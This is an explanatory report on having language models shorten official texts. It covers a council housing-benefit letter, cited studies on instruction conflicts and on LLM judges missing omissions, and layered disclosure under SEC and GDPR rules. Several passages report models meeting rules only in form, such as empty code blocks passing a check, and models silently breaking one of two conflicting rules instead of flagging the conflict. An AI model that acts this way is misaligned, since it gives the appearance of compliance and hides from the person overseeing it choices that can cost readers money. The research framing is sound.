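A list of questions can strongly influence what a model includes. In *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to summarize scientific papers for the public by following a plan written as questions. In one test, they removed the questions that prompted a particular type of explanation, and that type's share of the summary fell from 7.9% to 2.1%. This model was trained to follow such plans, so a chatbot given the questions in a prompt may follow them less closely.

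A vague question allows a vague answer, such as "You can ask us to look at this again" in response to "Can I challenge this?", so the officer's version adds "and by when?" Fahimi and colleagues found that every model they tested scored higher for answering a document's main questions than for conveying its main facts. On contracts, for example, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.75 for questions and 0.50 for facts. Part of the gap exists because facts were scored more strictly, but a council that checks only questions would be using the more lenient test.

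### Kinds of content that must stay

An officer can require all deadlines to stay without having read the document, so this kind of rule suits long texts and large batches. The prompt for summarising EU laws in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* is a real example. It lists five kinds of content:

- the type of law and its legal basis
- what and whom it covers
- the main obligations, prohibitions and entitlements
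- the key definitions
- the date it takes effect and any transitional rules

The prompt also protects the wording. The model has to keep "shall", "may" and "should" distinct and copy the numbers of articles exactly.

Telling a model to keep exact wording is useful even when it usually does so anyway. In *Automatic Simplification of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions*, Vehomäki and Kaski (2026) asked GPT-4o to simplify public descriptions of software security flaws. It mostly kept version numbers unchanged, but it rounded version 4.3000000025 to 4.3. They suggest stating in the prompt that version numbers must not change.

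"Keep the main points" looks like a rule of this type, but it has the same weakness as "keep the meaning". Fahimi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label every fact in a source as main or supporting. In a page of camera settings, it labelled as supporting the fact that blocking camera access doesn't block Windows Hello, a sign-in feature. Someone who switches the camera off for privacy might consider that exception important. Their score for a summary also penalises supporting facts:

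score = (share of main facts kept) × (1 − share of supporting facts kept)

Suppose a model labels A, B, C and F in the council letter as main and the rest as supporting. A version with only those four scores 1. The tenant's preferred version (A, C, D and H) scores 2/4 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.25, partly because it includes the 14-day rule. An instruction should therefore mention exceptions and conditions.

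Rules about which kinds of content to keep also don't account for length. In the council letter, a rule to keep amounts, rights, deadlines and warnings covers A, C, D and G, which total 46 words.

### Named units and permissions

When a person names the units to keep, the model only has to write the text. *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022) defined a task of this kind, in which the model receives a document with highlighted passages. The new text has to contain every detail in the highlights and as little else as possible.

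The officer should name the content, not just a word that ought to appear. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 kinds of rule that a program could check. When a required word was the only rule, models included it 98% of the time. But models can satisfy a rule without doing what it was for. When Vasileva required blocks of computer code, 82% of the responses that passed contained empty blocks. Similarly, "We review all payments every year" contains the word "review" but tells the tenant nothing about challenging the decision.

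Permissions specify what the model may do with each unit: keep it word for word, reword it, drop it, or ask first. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) used a similar list, but had the model choose whether to rephrase, delete, split, ignore or merge each sentence before rewriting it. An officer who fills in the list beforehand keeps control of what gets deleted.

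Marking the sentences that must stay word for word is the most reliable method for a letter that goes to thousands of tenants, because a program can check that they haven't changed. It is impractical for a 60-page policy that nobody has time to mark up. Keeping the wording fixed can also preserve phrases that made the letter hard to read.

### A full instruction for the council letter

The officer can combine all six kinds of instruction:

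> Shorten the letter below to at most 44 words for a tenant whose housing payment has changed. The tenant will read it alone, will not receive the full letter, and needs to decide whether to ask for a review, and when. The new version must answer these questions: How much will I get, and from when? Can I challenge this, and by when? What happens to my payment while I wait? Keep these sentences word for word: "From 1 June your housing payment is £84 a week." "You have the right to ask for a review within one month." "If you ask within 14 days, the old rate continues until the review ends." Ask me before you drop or reword this sentence: "You must tell us if your household's income changes again." If there is room, add the telephone number and hours first, then the reason for the change. You may reword these. You may drop everything else. Do not change any amount, date, deadline or telephone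 number, or add anything that is not in the letter. If you cannot follow all these rules, do not choose between them. Tell me which ones conflict, by how many words, and what I could change. Under the finished letter, list everything you dropped or reworded. The list does not count towards the 44 words.

The three fixed sentences (A, C and D) take 36 words. The duty to report changes (F) doesn't fit in the remaining eight, so the model has to ask the officer whether to drop it. If the officer agrees, the telephone number (H) takes up exactly those eight words.

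The list of changes has to be separate from the letter. In an audit of an earlier version of the test, Vasileva found models that avoided "j" as instructed, then broke the rule by adding a note that mentioned "j". A note inside the council letter would likewise count toward the word limit, and it might also reach the tenant.

### When the rules don't fit the limit

Suppose the officer replies that F must stay too, word for word. A, C, D and F total 46 words, two over the limit. The model can report the conflict, exceed the limit or break one of the must-keep rules.

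Two extra words do no harm if 44 was a rough target, but they may make the letter unusable if it has to fit a fixed space on a form. The instruction doesn't specify which is the case. If the model drops D instead, the letter fits, but the tenant may lose money. The officer can make that choice only if the model reports the conflict.

A useful report also includes options. The officer could raise the limit to 46 words, drop F, or shorten F to "Tell us if your household's income changes again", which brings the letter to 44 words. But without "You must", a tenant may mistake a legal duty for a request.

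Models often don't point out conflicting instructions unless someone tells them to. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictory rules to ordinary requests, such as asking for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user most often, but in only 45% of cases.

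The models in Lee and colleagues' study acknowledged that two roles were incompatible in 72% of direct checks but in only 22% of their answers to ordinary tasks, so failing to notice the incompatibility isn't the main problem.

He and colleagues also tested a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask about them. With one conflict in the request, GPT-4o asked for clarification 96% of the time, up from 1%. But it also asked about nonexistent conflicts in 40% of the conflict-free requests. Newer models may judge this better. For a word limit, the council doesn't need to rely on the model's judgment, because a program can count the words in the fixed sentences before the model starts.

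Some evidence indicates which rule a model will break if it doesn't report the conflict. Vasileva included 444 sets of rules that no text could satisfy. In sets where many rules competed, models included the required words in 53% to 73% of cases but hit an exact word count in only 2% to 7%. This suggests that a model is more likely to exceed the limit than to drop a sentence the officer had named, although an exact count is harder to meet than an upper limit. In a study by He and colleagues, models were also more likely to follow whichever of two conflicting rules came later.

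### Following many rules at once

Even compatible rules become harder to follow together. With eight rules, the models Vasileva tested met any given rule about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% success rate at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

The failures were nearly independent, so the chance of breaking at least one rule rises quickly as rules are added. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time will follow all eight about 66% of the time. Vasileva's rules included odd ones, such as making the sentence lengths form a palindrome, which are much harder than copying three sentences. The exact rates therefore don't apply to the council letter, but an officer who keeps adding rules should still expect more failures.

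Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Planning before writing gave no consistent benefit. Having the model check and correct its work raised the rate of complete success by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. Letting the models try each task five times also helped, but less than expected, because they tended to repeat the same mistake.

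Another approach is to handle the requirements in sequence. *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that adjusts one property of a summary at a time and searches for the best order. The system met combined requirements better than models that planned for themselves. For the council letter, a simpler solution is to have software insert the three fixed sentences, so the model only has to fill the last eight words.

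### Planning before rewriting

Planning may still help a model choose content, even if it doesn't help with formal rules. *Progressive Document-level Text Simplification via Large Language Models* (2025) bases its method on how human editors work, first establishing the document's purpose and main topics, then rephrasing or deleting sentences within each topic. For whole documents, *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* has the model write a summary first and use it as a guide. This should keep the text coherent, but if the summary omits the 14-day rule, it won't help keep that rule in the simplified text.

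A model can also simplify text well without a plan. In *Example-Guided Prompting for Document-Level Text Simplification*, Perstin and Färber (2026) put examples of earlier simplifications in the prompt. The results matched or beat those of PlanSimp, a system that plans its edits. A council could supply its best past letters in the same way, but the model might then copy their omissions as well as their style.

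The main advantage of a plan is that the officer can see it before the text is written and object straight away if it marks D for deletion. The officer still has to compare the finished letter with the plan, because a model's output doesn't always match its stated order of importance.

### Putting missing content back

A system can simplify the text first and then restore what went missing, instead of having everything specified in advance. Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues tested this in *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (2025) on 50 rheumatology texts from the *British Medical Journal* that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had simplified.

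Two programs identified missing content. One listed medical terms, such as diseases and treatments, that appeared in the original but not in the simplified text. The other found words that appeared at least two times in the original but fewer than two times in the simplified text. GPT-4 then received both texts and a list of missing items, with instructions to work the items in naturally and keep the language simple.

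The researchers compared five lists. They scored each resulting text on how similar its meaning was to the original's (1 means identical) and how many words the two texts shared.

| What GPT-4 put back | Similarity in meaning | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 0.506 |
| All missing terms | 0.916 | 0.656 |
| All missing words | 0.899 | 0.624 |
| The three terms GPT-4 ranked highest | 0.876 | 0.536 |
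| Three random terms | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| As many random terms as there were missing words | 0.897 | 0.605 |

Nandiraju and colleagues found that restoring every missing term worked best. Restoring the three terms GPT-4 ranked highest scored barely better on meaning than restoring three random terms, and slightly worse on word overlap. They conclude that current tools can find missing terms but are not much use for ranking them.

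But the measure Nandiraju and colleagues used favours keeping more. They assumed that a text more similar to the original was more complete, and by that standard the best simplification is the original itself. The full list of missing terms scored higher than the top three largely because it was longer, and even the longer random list scored higher than GPT-4's selection. Githinji and colleagues similarly found that their two models' longer simplifications tended to score as closer in meaning to the source (a correlation of 0.6).

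The similarity score also can't show whether GPT-4 chose the right three terms, because restoring a vital warning may barely change it. GPT-4 ranked the terms by how much they mattered to "the overall meaning of the text", and the prompt named no reader or purpose. The study didn't test whether the longer versions were still easy to read. It also set no length limit, but a writer limited to 44 words can't restore everything.

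The search for missing words would also work badly on the council letter. If a model cut both C and D, the program would detect that "review" was missing, because the original uses it twice. It would not detect that both deadlines were missing, because "month" and "14" each appear only once.

A person can supply the list instead. Vehomäki and Kaski showed GPT-4o's 40 simplified security descriptions to 12 experts in the field, who accepted only 5 without changes. GPT-4o then revised the other 35 using the experts' comments. For the council letter, a program could list the units the draft leaves out, and a welfare adviser could mark the ones to restore.

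## Detecting what was left out

A welfare adviser can restore a missing point only if somebody notices it's missing. Suppose a draft of the council letter gives the new payment as £48 a week. A checker can look up that figure in the original and see that it should be £84. But if the draft never mentions the right to a review, every sentence in it may be correct, and nothing in the draft shows the checker what is missing. To find the omission, the checker has to start from the original and look for each of its points in the draft.

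A person can do that for an 88-word letter in a minute or two. A council that shortens thousands of documents would probably use an LLM judge, and LLM judges have so far been much better at finding wrong content than missing content.

### Missing lines and missing answers

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on the code. When three of the models had to find inserted lines in poems and code instead, they all scored at least 86.

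Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the parts of its input to one another. Attention works on words that are present, and a gap contains none. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers marked each place where a line was missing, which fits this explanation. But someone checking a shortened letter can't add such markers without already knowing what is missing. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so a letter that has lost a single deadline may be harder to check than one that has lost half its content.

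Scores depended heavily on the kind of text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.4 on the numbers and 87.3 on the poems, but only 30.9 on the code. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. A shortened letter is harder to check than a poem in one respect, because the model that shortened it has usually reworded it too. The checker can't just compare lines, so it has to recognise that "look at this again" refers to a review.

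*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can repair an answer key, here a list of all the words with a given meaning. The researchers made two versions of each of 240 keys, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words removed. Two smaller models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A model with 72 billion parameters restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported words for each key that had nothing missing.

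GPT-5.1 caught more errors but also raised many false alarms. In a version of the test where it could see all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", it caught 94% of the additions and 64% of the omissions. It also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct keys and adding words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be due to chance.

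Chen and colleagues argue that a reviewer can challenge any word on a list, but has to think of a missing word to notice its absence. Repeated review therefore tends to remove wrong entries but leave the gaps.

Someone checking a shortened letter has an advantage, because the original contains everything that could be missing. But GPT-5.1's result with the 15 visible words shows that having the candidates in view isn't enough, and a model also has to go through them. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason before writing such a list itself, its F1 score rose from 0.67 to 0.98. They think reasoning let it apply the rule to one word at a time.

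### Missing facts in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies a task much closer to the council's. AI scribes draft the doctor's note from a medical consultation, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. In three published audits the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

To test the judges, the researchers needed notes with a known gap. All 98 of the clinicians' own notes that they audited from public collections differed from their transcripts in at least one way that could affect care, so they couldn't treat such notes as complete. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match, and made flawed copies with one change each. This produced 500 pairs of corrected and flawed notes. The flawed copy has a fact removed in 298 pairs and a statement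 added or altered in the other 202. The consultations were simulated or written for research and involved no real patients.

Each of the eight judge designs checked either accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and judged each note either once or eight times. Fox and colleagues counted how often a judge rated the flawed note below its clean twin, with a tie counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

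In real use, a judge has to assess each note without a complete version to compare it with. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged more than 40% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes.

Changing the instructions helped only a little. One judge that the researchers already used had a prompt that said "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line made no improvement. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26%, but the judge still wrongly flagged 12% of complete notes. Giving one judge more room to reason raised its result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but results on additions rose too, so the gap didn't close. Judges built on a model from another developer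 showed the same gap.

People may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only roughly a quarter to a third of each. That was a different task, so the comparison is loose.

### Listing the facts, then checking each one

It did help to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions that each give the judge something to look for. Fox and colleagues built a system that does this in four steps.

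1. A model reads the transcript and lists the facts that matter clinically, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so gaps in the note can't influence the list.
2. A second model removes duplicates and anything the transcript doesn't support. It grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge takes each fact in turn and decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. The system then looks again for any fact that the judge called absent.
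4. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

The other version puts the same procedure into a single prompt. A program that improves prompts by trial and error wrote the prompt, which mainly tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one. It worked only when the model had room to reason. The model scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The researchers ran the prompt three times and used the majority result.

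| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

Both versions are far better than asking an open question, but they still miss most omissions, so a text that passes may easily have lost something. The single prompt finds more omissions and costs about a tenth as much, but if it returns a score of 9, an officer knows only to reread the whole letter. With separate steps, the officer would learn that the 14-day deadline is missing and could check that in seconds.

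The listing step seems to be the more reliable part. When the researchers tested a similar procedure on 27 consultations that already had fact lists written by people, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts and found others that the people had missed.

On a subset of the notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the share of facts that the note contains caught 7.6%. Both used the same answers and had the same rate of false alarms. The threshold caught fewer because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the share, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

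The judge also has to answer separately for each fact. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but asked for one overall score, the judge's result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The result was 0.79 with a similar list and a separate answer for each fact. An officer who pastes a checklist into a prompt and asks "How complete is this letter?" would probably get only a small part of the benefit.

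### Where the method fails

Both versions miss nearly all omissions when the note states the same fact elsewhere. For example, a doctor may record a finding under "examination" and mention it again when explaining the diagnosis. If only the first mention is missing, the judge finds the second and counts the fact as present. The system with separate steps flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four.

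It is debatable whether these are omissions, since the information is still there. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where someone looking up the examination wouldn't see it. This hardly matters in a 44-word letter that a tenant can read in full, but in a two-page summary of a housing policy, most readers may miss a deadline that appears only in a closing note about complaints.

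Thresholds also don't carry over to new material. Fox and colleagues ran both versions on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. Detection rose to 51.7% for the separate steps and 85.1% for the single prompt, but false alarms rose to 22.4% and 44.2%, because real notes leave out many facts at once. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others. A council would have to set its own threshold using letters that someone had already checked by hand.

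A fact list is also a poor way to find false statements, because a note can contain every fact on the list and still include an invented examination. The score from the separate steps reached only 0.66 on additions and alterations, below all eight ordinary judges, so a council would also need an accuracy check.

The researchers did this work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the system with separate steps themselves. They have released the test notes, prompts and judgments, so others can check the results. On ten notes where that system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician sided with the system every time without knowing which verdict came from which, but the physician was one of the authors. The system also resembles the method the researchers used to build the test, which could favour it. They answer that a simpler fact-listing method with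 different prompts did about as well at telling flawed notes from clean ones.

### Earlier fact-based checks

Before this study, the Pyramid method already split texts into small facts, called content units, and checked them one by one by hand. Checking whether each fact in the source appears in the new text finds omissions, while the reverse check finds false statements. Questions can be used instead of facts, as when Trienes and colleagues measured which questions could still be answered from summaries of different lengths.

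*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) measures omissions in summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. It uses GPT-4 to list the facts in the conversation, find those missing from the summary, and grade each missing fact by how much it matters for the diagnosis. A critical fact counts as 1, an important one as 0.5 and any other as 0.1. In the paper's example, a woman called Stephanie complained of tiredness, and the summary left out her low haemoglobin (1) and her trip to the mountains of Vermont (0.1). The trip could become critical if her doctor suspected Lyme disease, so a fact's importance depends on the case.

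They also gave each fact a uniqueness score, to protect evidence for unlikely diagnoses. If several facts point to the same underlying problem, each scores 1 divided by their number, so pain and swelling that both suggest inflammation score 1/2 each. A fact that alone points to a diagnosis scores 1. Having eaten iceberg lettuce, for instance, may be the only sign of a Listeria infection. The penalty for a summary is then:

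penalty = Σ max(importance, uniqueness), added up over all the missing facts

By this reasoning, the 14-day deadline would score 1 even if most people thought it minor, because nothing else in the council letter hints at it. But the total penalty is the same for one critical omission as for ten trivial ones that each score 0.1 on both measures, and a text that has lost half its words may well have ten trivial omissions. Fox and colleagues avoid this problem by acting on any single critical fact.

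Three doctors reviewed GPT-4's judgments on 330 facts. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. These figures may be a little high, because the doctors could see some of GPT-4's answers before giving their own. Some of the disagreement over what was missing may come from Schumacher and colleagues' strict definition. If the patient reported severe pain and the summary mentioned only pain, the fact counted as missing.

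### Agreeing on which facts matter

A detector that acts on critical facts depends on the grades, and models don't naturally agree on them. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same details without guidance, their agreement on Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The researchers then wrote a rubric that asks what would happen if the note omitted the fact or got it wrong:

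1. Would a competent doctor, or the next clinician to read the note, plausibly do something different? If so, the fact is critical.
2. If not, would the error remove a safety net or create a risk for later? If so, the fact is also critical.
3. If not, would the error seriously weaken the note as a record? If so, the fact is supporting.
4. Otherwise, the fact is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower one. In the rubric's examples, a drug allergy is critical, while the fact that a patient lives alone is supporting unless some immediate action depends on it.

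With the rubric, agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.66. Fox and colleagues point out that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the graders and the details also changed. The first comes from two generations of one model family grading 171 details, and the second from models of two different families grading 683. When the researchers used the rubric in a comparison closer to the original one, agreement was 0.50 to 0.56, so the rubric probably explains most of the improvement.

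Agreement between models doesn't show that the grades are right. The rubric made models grade more severely. One graded 64% of a set of details as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study used the rubric on 12 findings from related work and gave nine the expected grade and the other three a grade one step away. But when the physician author reviewed ten facts that had triggered a flag, they called only one critical at first and six after reconsidering, though they thought all ten mattered clinically.

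### A fact list for the council letter

The rubric is easy to adapt. A fact in the council letter is critical if a tenant who didn't know it might act differently now or lose money later. It is supporting if leaving it out would only make the letter less complete or harder to rely on. Suppose a model returns this draft, which has 43 words:

> From 1 June your housing payment is £84 a week because your income has risen. You can ask us to look at this again. The old rate continues until the review ends. You can phone us on 01632 960142, weekdays from 9 to 5.

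An accuracy check might well pass the AI's version. Its sentence about the old rate appears word for word in the original, as the second half of unit D. Checking the version against a list of facts gives a different result.

| Fact in the original | Unit | Grade | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new payment is £84 a week | A | Critical | Yes |
| It starts on 1 June | A | Critical | Yes |
| The tenant's income has risen | B | Supporting | Yes |
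| The tenant has the right to ask for a review | C | Critical | Partly |
| The tenant has one month to ask | C | Critical | No |
| The old rate can continue until the review ends | D | Critical | Yes |
| For this, the tenant must ask within 14 days | D | Critical | No |
| The council applied regulation 12(3) | E | Supporting | No |
| The tenant must report changes in income | F | Critical | No |
| The council will recover overpayments | G | Supporting | No |
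| The telephone number and hours | H | Supporting | Yes |

The list separates the 14-day condition from the promise that depends on it. If it combined them into one fact, a lenient judge might find the old rate in the draft and count all of unit D as present. Some of the grades are debatable. The reason for the change would be critical for a tenant whose income hasn't risen, just as the trip to Vermont would be for a patient with Lyme disease.

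The rule about critical facts flags this draft because two deadlines and the duty to report changes are missing. It doesn't flag the weakened right to a review, because part of that right is still there. The officer could make the rule stricter by counting a critical fact as missing unless all of it survives, as Schumacher and colleagues did.

But the rule would also flag every other version that fits the length budget, because the units containing the critical facts (A, C, D and F) are together two words over the limit. A doctor can usually add a line to a clinical note, so a missing critical fact is probably a mistake. The council letter has to lose half its words, so the officer will have left some facts out on purpose. An officer who gets a warning about every draft will soon stop reading the warnings.

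The detector therefore needs a record of what the officer has already agreed to drop, as well as a grade for each fact. If the officer has approved dropping F, the system can list it as a planned cut and warn only about the two deadlines. The officer can then restore C and D in full and cut the reason for the change, which gives the 44-word version with A, C, D and H. That version still doesn't tell tenants to report changes in income, but the officer saw that fact and its grade on the list and decided to leave it out.

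## Layered versions: a short text linked to the full one

A tenant who receives only the 44-word letter can't find out from it that they must report changes in income (F). If the council links the short letter to the full one, the tenant can still find that duty there. This is layered disclosure, in which a short first version leads to fuller versions of the same content. It reduces the harm from leaving the wrong things out of the short version, but only for readers who click through.

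### Conditions for a sound set of layers

A link to the original isn't enough by itself. A sound set of layers meets three conditions:

- Each longer layer contains everything in the shorter ones.
- Every statement in a short layer leads to the passage it came from.
- A reader who acts on the first layer alone comes to no harm.

A longer version can leave out something a shorter one includes, even if each is the best possible for its length. By the tenant's weights, the best 30-word version of the council letter is A, C and H, and the best 36-word version is A, C and D. A tenant who moved from the shorter version to the longer one would gain the 14-day rule but lose the telephone number. The same can happen if an officer asks a language model for three lengths in three separate requests. It is safer to cut the full letter to a middle version and then shorten that version. An outline like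 Gong and colleagues' hierarchy, in which lower levels add detail to the points above them, also produces versions that each contain the shorter ones.

Links to source passages let a reader check the short version against the original. But if the short version leaves a unit out entirely, it has no sentence to attach a link to. If the first layer never mentions reporting changes in income, the tenant can reach F only through a general link to the full letter, and has no particular reason to follow it.

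Safety is the hardest condition to check because it requires judging what readers will do. "The old rate continues until the review ends" is unsafe in a first layer even if the 14-day condition is one click away, because a tenant who believes the sentence has no reason to look for a condition.

### Three layers of the council letter

| Layer | Units | Words | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, C, D, H | 44 | Every tenant |
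| Second | The first layer plus B, F and G | 72 | Tenants who want the reason and their duties |
| Third | The second layer plus E | 88 | Advisers, and tenants who challenge the decision |

The first layer reads:

> From 1 June your housing payment is £84 a week. You have the right to ask for a review within one month. If you ask within 14 days, the old rate continues until the review ends. You can phone 01632 960142 on weekdays from 9 to 5.

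On a screen, each sentence can be a link, so linking adds no words. On paper, the note "The full letter is printed on the back" adds eight words, as many as the telephone number.

A tenant can safely decide about a review from these 44 words. They are less safe over a longer period, because a tenant who gets a pay rise in the autumn and doesn't report it may end up in debt to the council. If the council's number is already in the letterhead, the officer can replace the last eight words with "Tell us if your household's income changes again". A tenant who mistakes this duty for a request but follows it still does the right thing, and the second layer states the duty in full. Layering can therefore make a slightly vague statement acceptable, as long as acting on it is safe.

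### The summary prospectus

Investment funds in the US have used layers for more than 15 years. A fund's prospectus, the legal document describing it to investors, can run to hundreds of pages. In November 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted to make every mutual fund put a plain-English summary at the front. The summary must cover the fund's objectives, strategies, risks and costs, with brief information on who manages it, how to buy and sell shares, tax, and payments to the firms that sell it (SEC, 2008). A fund may send investors the summary alone if it puts the full prospectus online.

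The detailed rule, in the eCFR's *Summary Prospectuses for open-end management investment companies*, nearly meets the first two conditions. The summary must give the required items "and only that information", in a set order, so a fund can't fill the space with advertising. The information under those items must match the full prospectus. The web address at the start must lead directly to the documents, not the fund's home page. Anyone who asks for a paper copy must get one free within three business days.

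Readers must also be able to move back and forth between the summary and the full text. The fund can link each section of the summary to the matching section of the prospectus, or link the summary to the prospectus's table of contents. Section links are quicker, but a table of contents shows topics that the summary doesn't mention.

The full documents have to stay online for at least 90 days after the fund delivers the shares. A similar period would be long enough for a tenant to request a review of the housing payment, but the tenant may need to look up the duty to report changes a year later. The rule partly solves this problem by requiring that investors be able to save a permanent copy.

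### Shareholder reports

The SEC estimated that by 2022 about 92% of funds used summary prospectuses. It then extended the approach to the reports that funds send existing investors twice a year. According to the SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports for Mutual Funds and Exchange Traded Funds* (2022), which uses the term "layered disclosure", the average annual report was about 134 pages, and some had more than 1,000. The new rule moves much of that material out of the report.

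| Content of the old annual report | Where the 2022 rule puts it |
|---|---|
| Expenses and discussion of performance | In the short report, more concisely |
| Chart of the fund's holdings | In the short report |
| Disagreements with the fund's accountants | Summary in the short report, full account online and in a public filing |
| Financial statements, including the list of investments | Online and in a public filing |
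| Results of shareholder votes | Online and in a public filing |
| Pay of directors and officers | Online and in a public filing |
| Statement on managing liquidity risk | Removed from the report and not moved to the filing |

The rule also adds a section on material changes to the fund. Investors can ask for the filed information free of charge, on paper or electronically.

The SEC divided the content by audience. Ordinary investors get what the SEC considers particularly important for monitoring their investment, and the rest is for financial professionals and anyone else who wants more depth. The last row of the table shows that a reform described as layering can still delete some content.

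The regulator requires funds covered by the 2022 rule to send investors the first layer, the short report, on paper unless the investor has chosen electronic delivery. An earlier rule let funds mail a notice saying that the report was on a website. In *What the Tailored Shareholder Report Rules Get Right—and What They Miss*, the Investment Company Institute, which represents the fund industry, supports layering but wants electronic delivery to be the default because of the cost of mailing. It reports that the new documents are often two or three pages long. Funds have had to comply since 24 July 2024, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Requires Tailored Shareholder Reports and Amends Fund Advertising Rules*.

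The SEC's evidence that investors would benefit came mostly from what investors said they liked. In one survey of more than 2,000 fund investors, 91% said that sample short reports would be useful for monitoring their investments, and 78% thought the length was about right. Those answers don't show how many investors would open the longer documents, or whether anyone would invest better.

### Layered privacy notices in Europe

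The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lists what an organisation must tell people when it collects their personal data. It also requires the organisation to be concise, which is hard when the list is long. European data protection authorities recommend layered notices as a way to do both.

They advise organisations to put five things in the first layer: why they use the data, who is responsible for it, what rights people have, which uses will affect people most, and which uses could surprise them. The layers must not contradict one another, and people should be able to find the whole notice in one place. The first layer can also be a physical sign. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices* describes advice to put the most important information on a sign warning of a camera and the rest in a privacy notice.

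A particularly good rule for the first layer is to include anything that could surprise readers, because they won't look in the full text for something they don't suspect is there. In the council letter, that means putting the right to a review and the 14-day rule ahead of the reason for the change, which many tenants could guess.

The two systems differ in who chooses the contents of the first layer. The SEC fixes them for every fund. In Europe, lawmakers decided what the whole notice must contain, and the authorities recommend a core for the first layer. Each organisation chooses what else to put there and must be able to justify its choice. An organisation that makes money from a surprising use of data has a reason to mention that use late, as the council does with the review. In 2026, the authorities began a joint check on how organisations meet these duties. The EDPB's *CEF 2026* describes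 a plan to compare national findings in the second half of the year and then draft a joint report.

### Whether readers use the further layers

Two experiments from 2008 suggest that most readers of a layered version never see the full text. This weakens the argument that layering loses nothing because the full text remains available.

In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues gave each of 749 internet users one of 15 versions of a privacy policy and asked them questions about it. The versions described the practices of six companies, whose names the researchers replaced with "Acme". Six versions were ordinary policies, and six were standardised reports produced by the tool Privacy Finder. The other three were layered, with a one-screen summary linked to the full policy. Two of these came from the companies, and the researchers wrote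 the third.

The hardest question was whether the company could use the reader's phone number for telemarketing. People could answer yes, no or "the policy does not say", so a guess would be right about 33% of the time.

| Format | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Layered notice | 28% | 5.7 minutes |
| Ordinary policy | 39% | 8.2 minutes |
| Privacy Finder report | 61% | 5.5 minutes |

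The comparison makes layering look slightly worse than it was, because the experiment included layered notices for only three of the six companies. Those companies' ordinary policies averaged about 35% on this question, so the real gap between layered notices and ordinary policies was probably closer to seven points than eleven. The layered notice the researchers wrote did better than the same company's ordinary policy.

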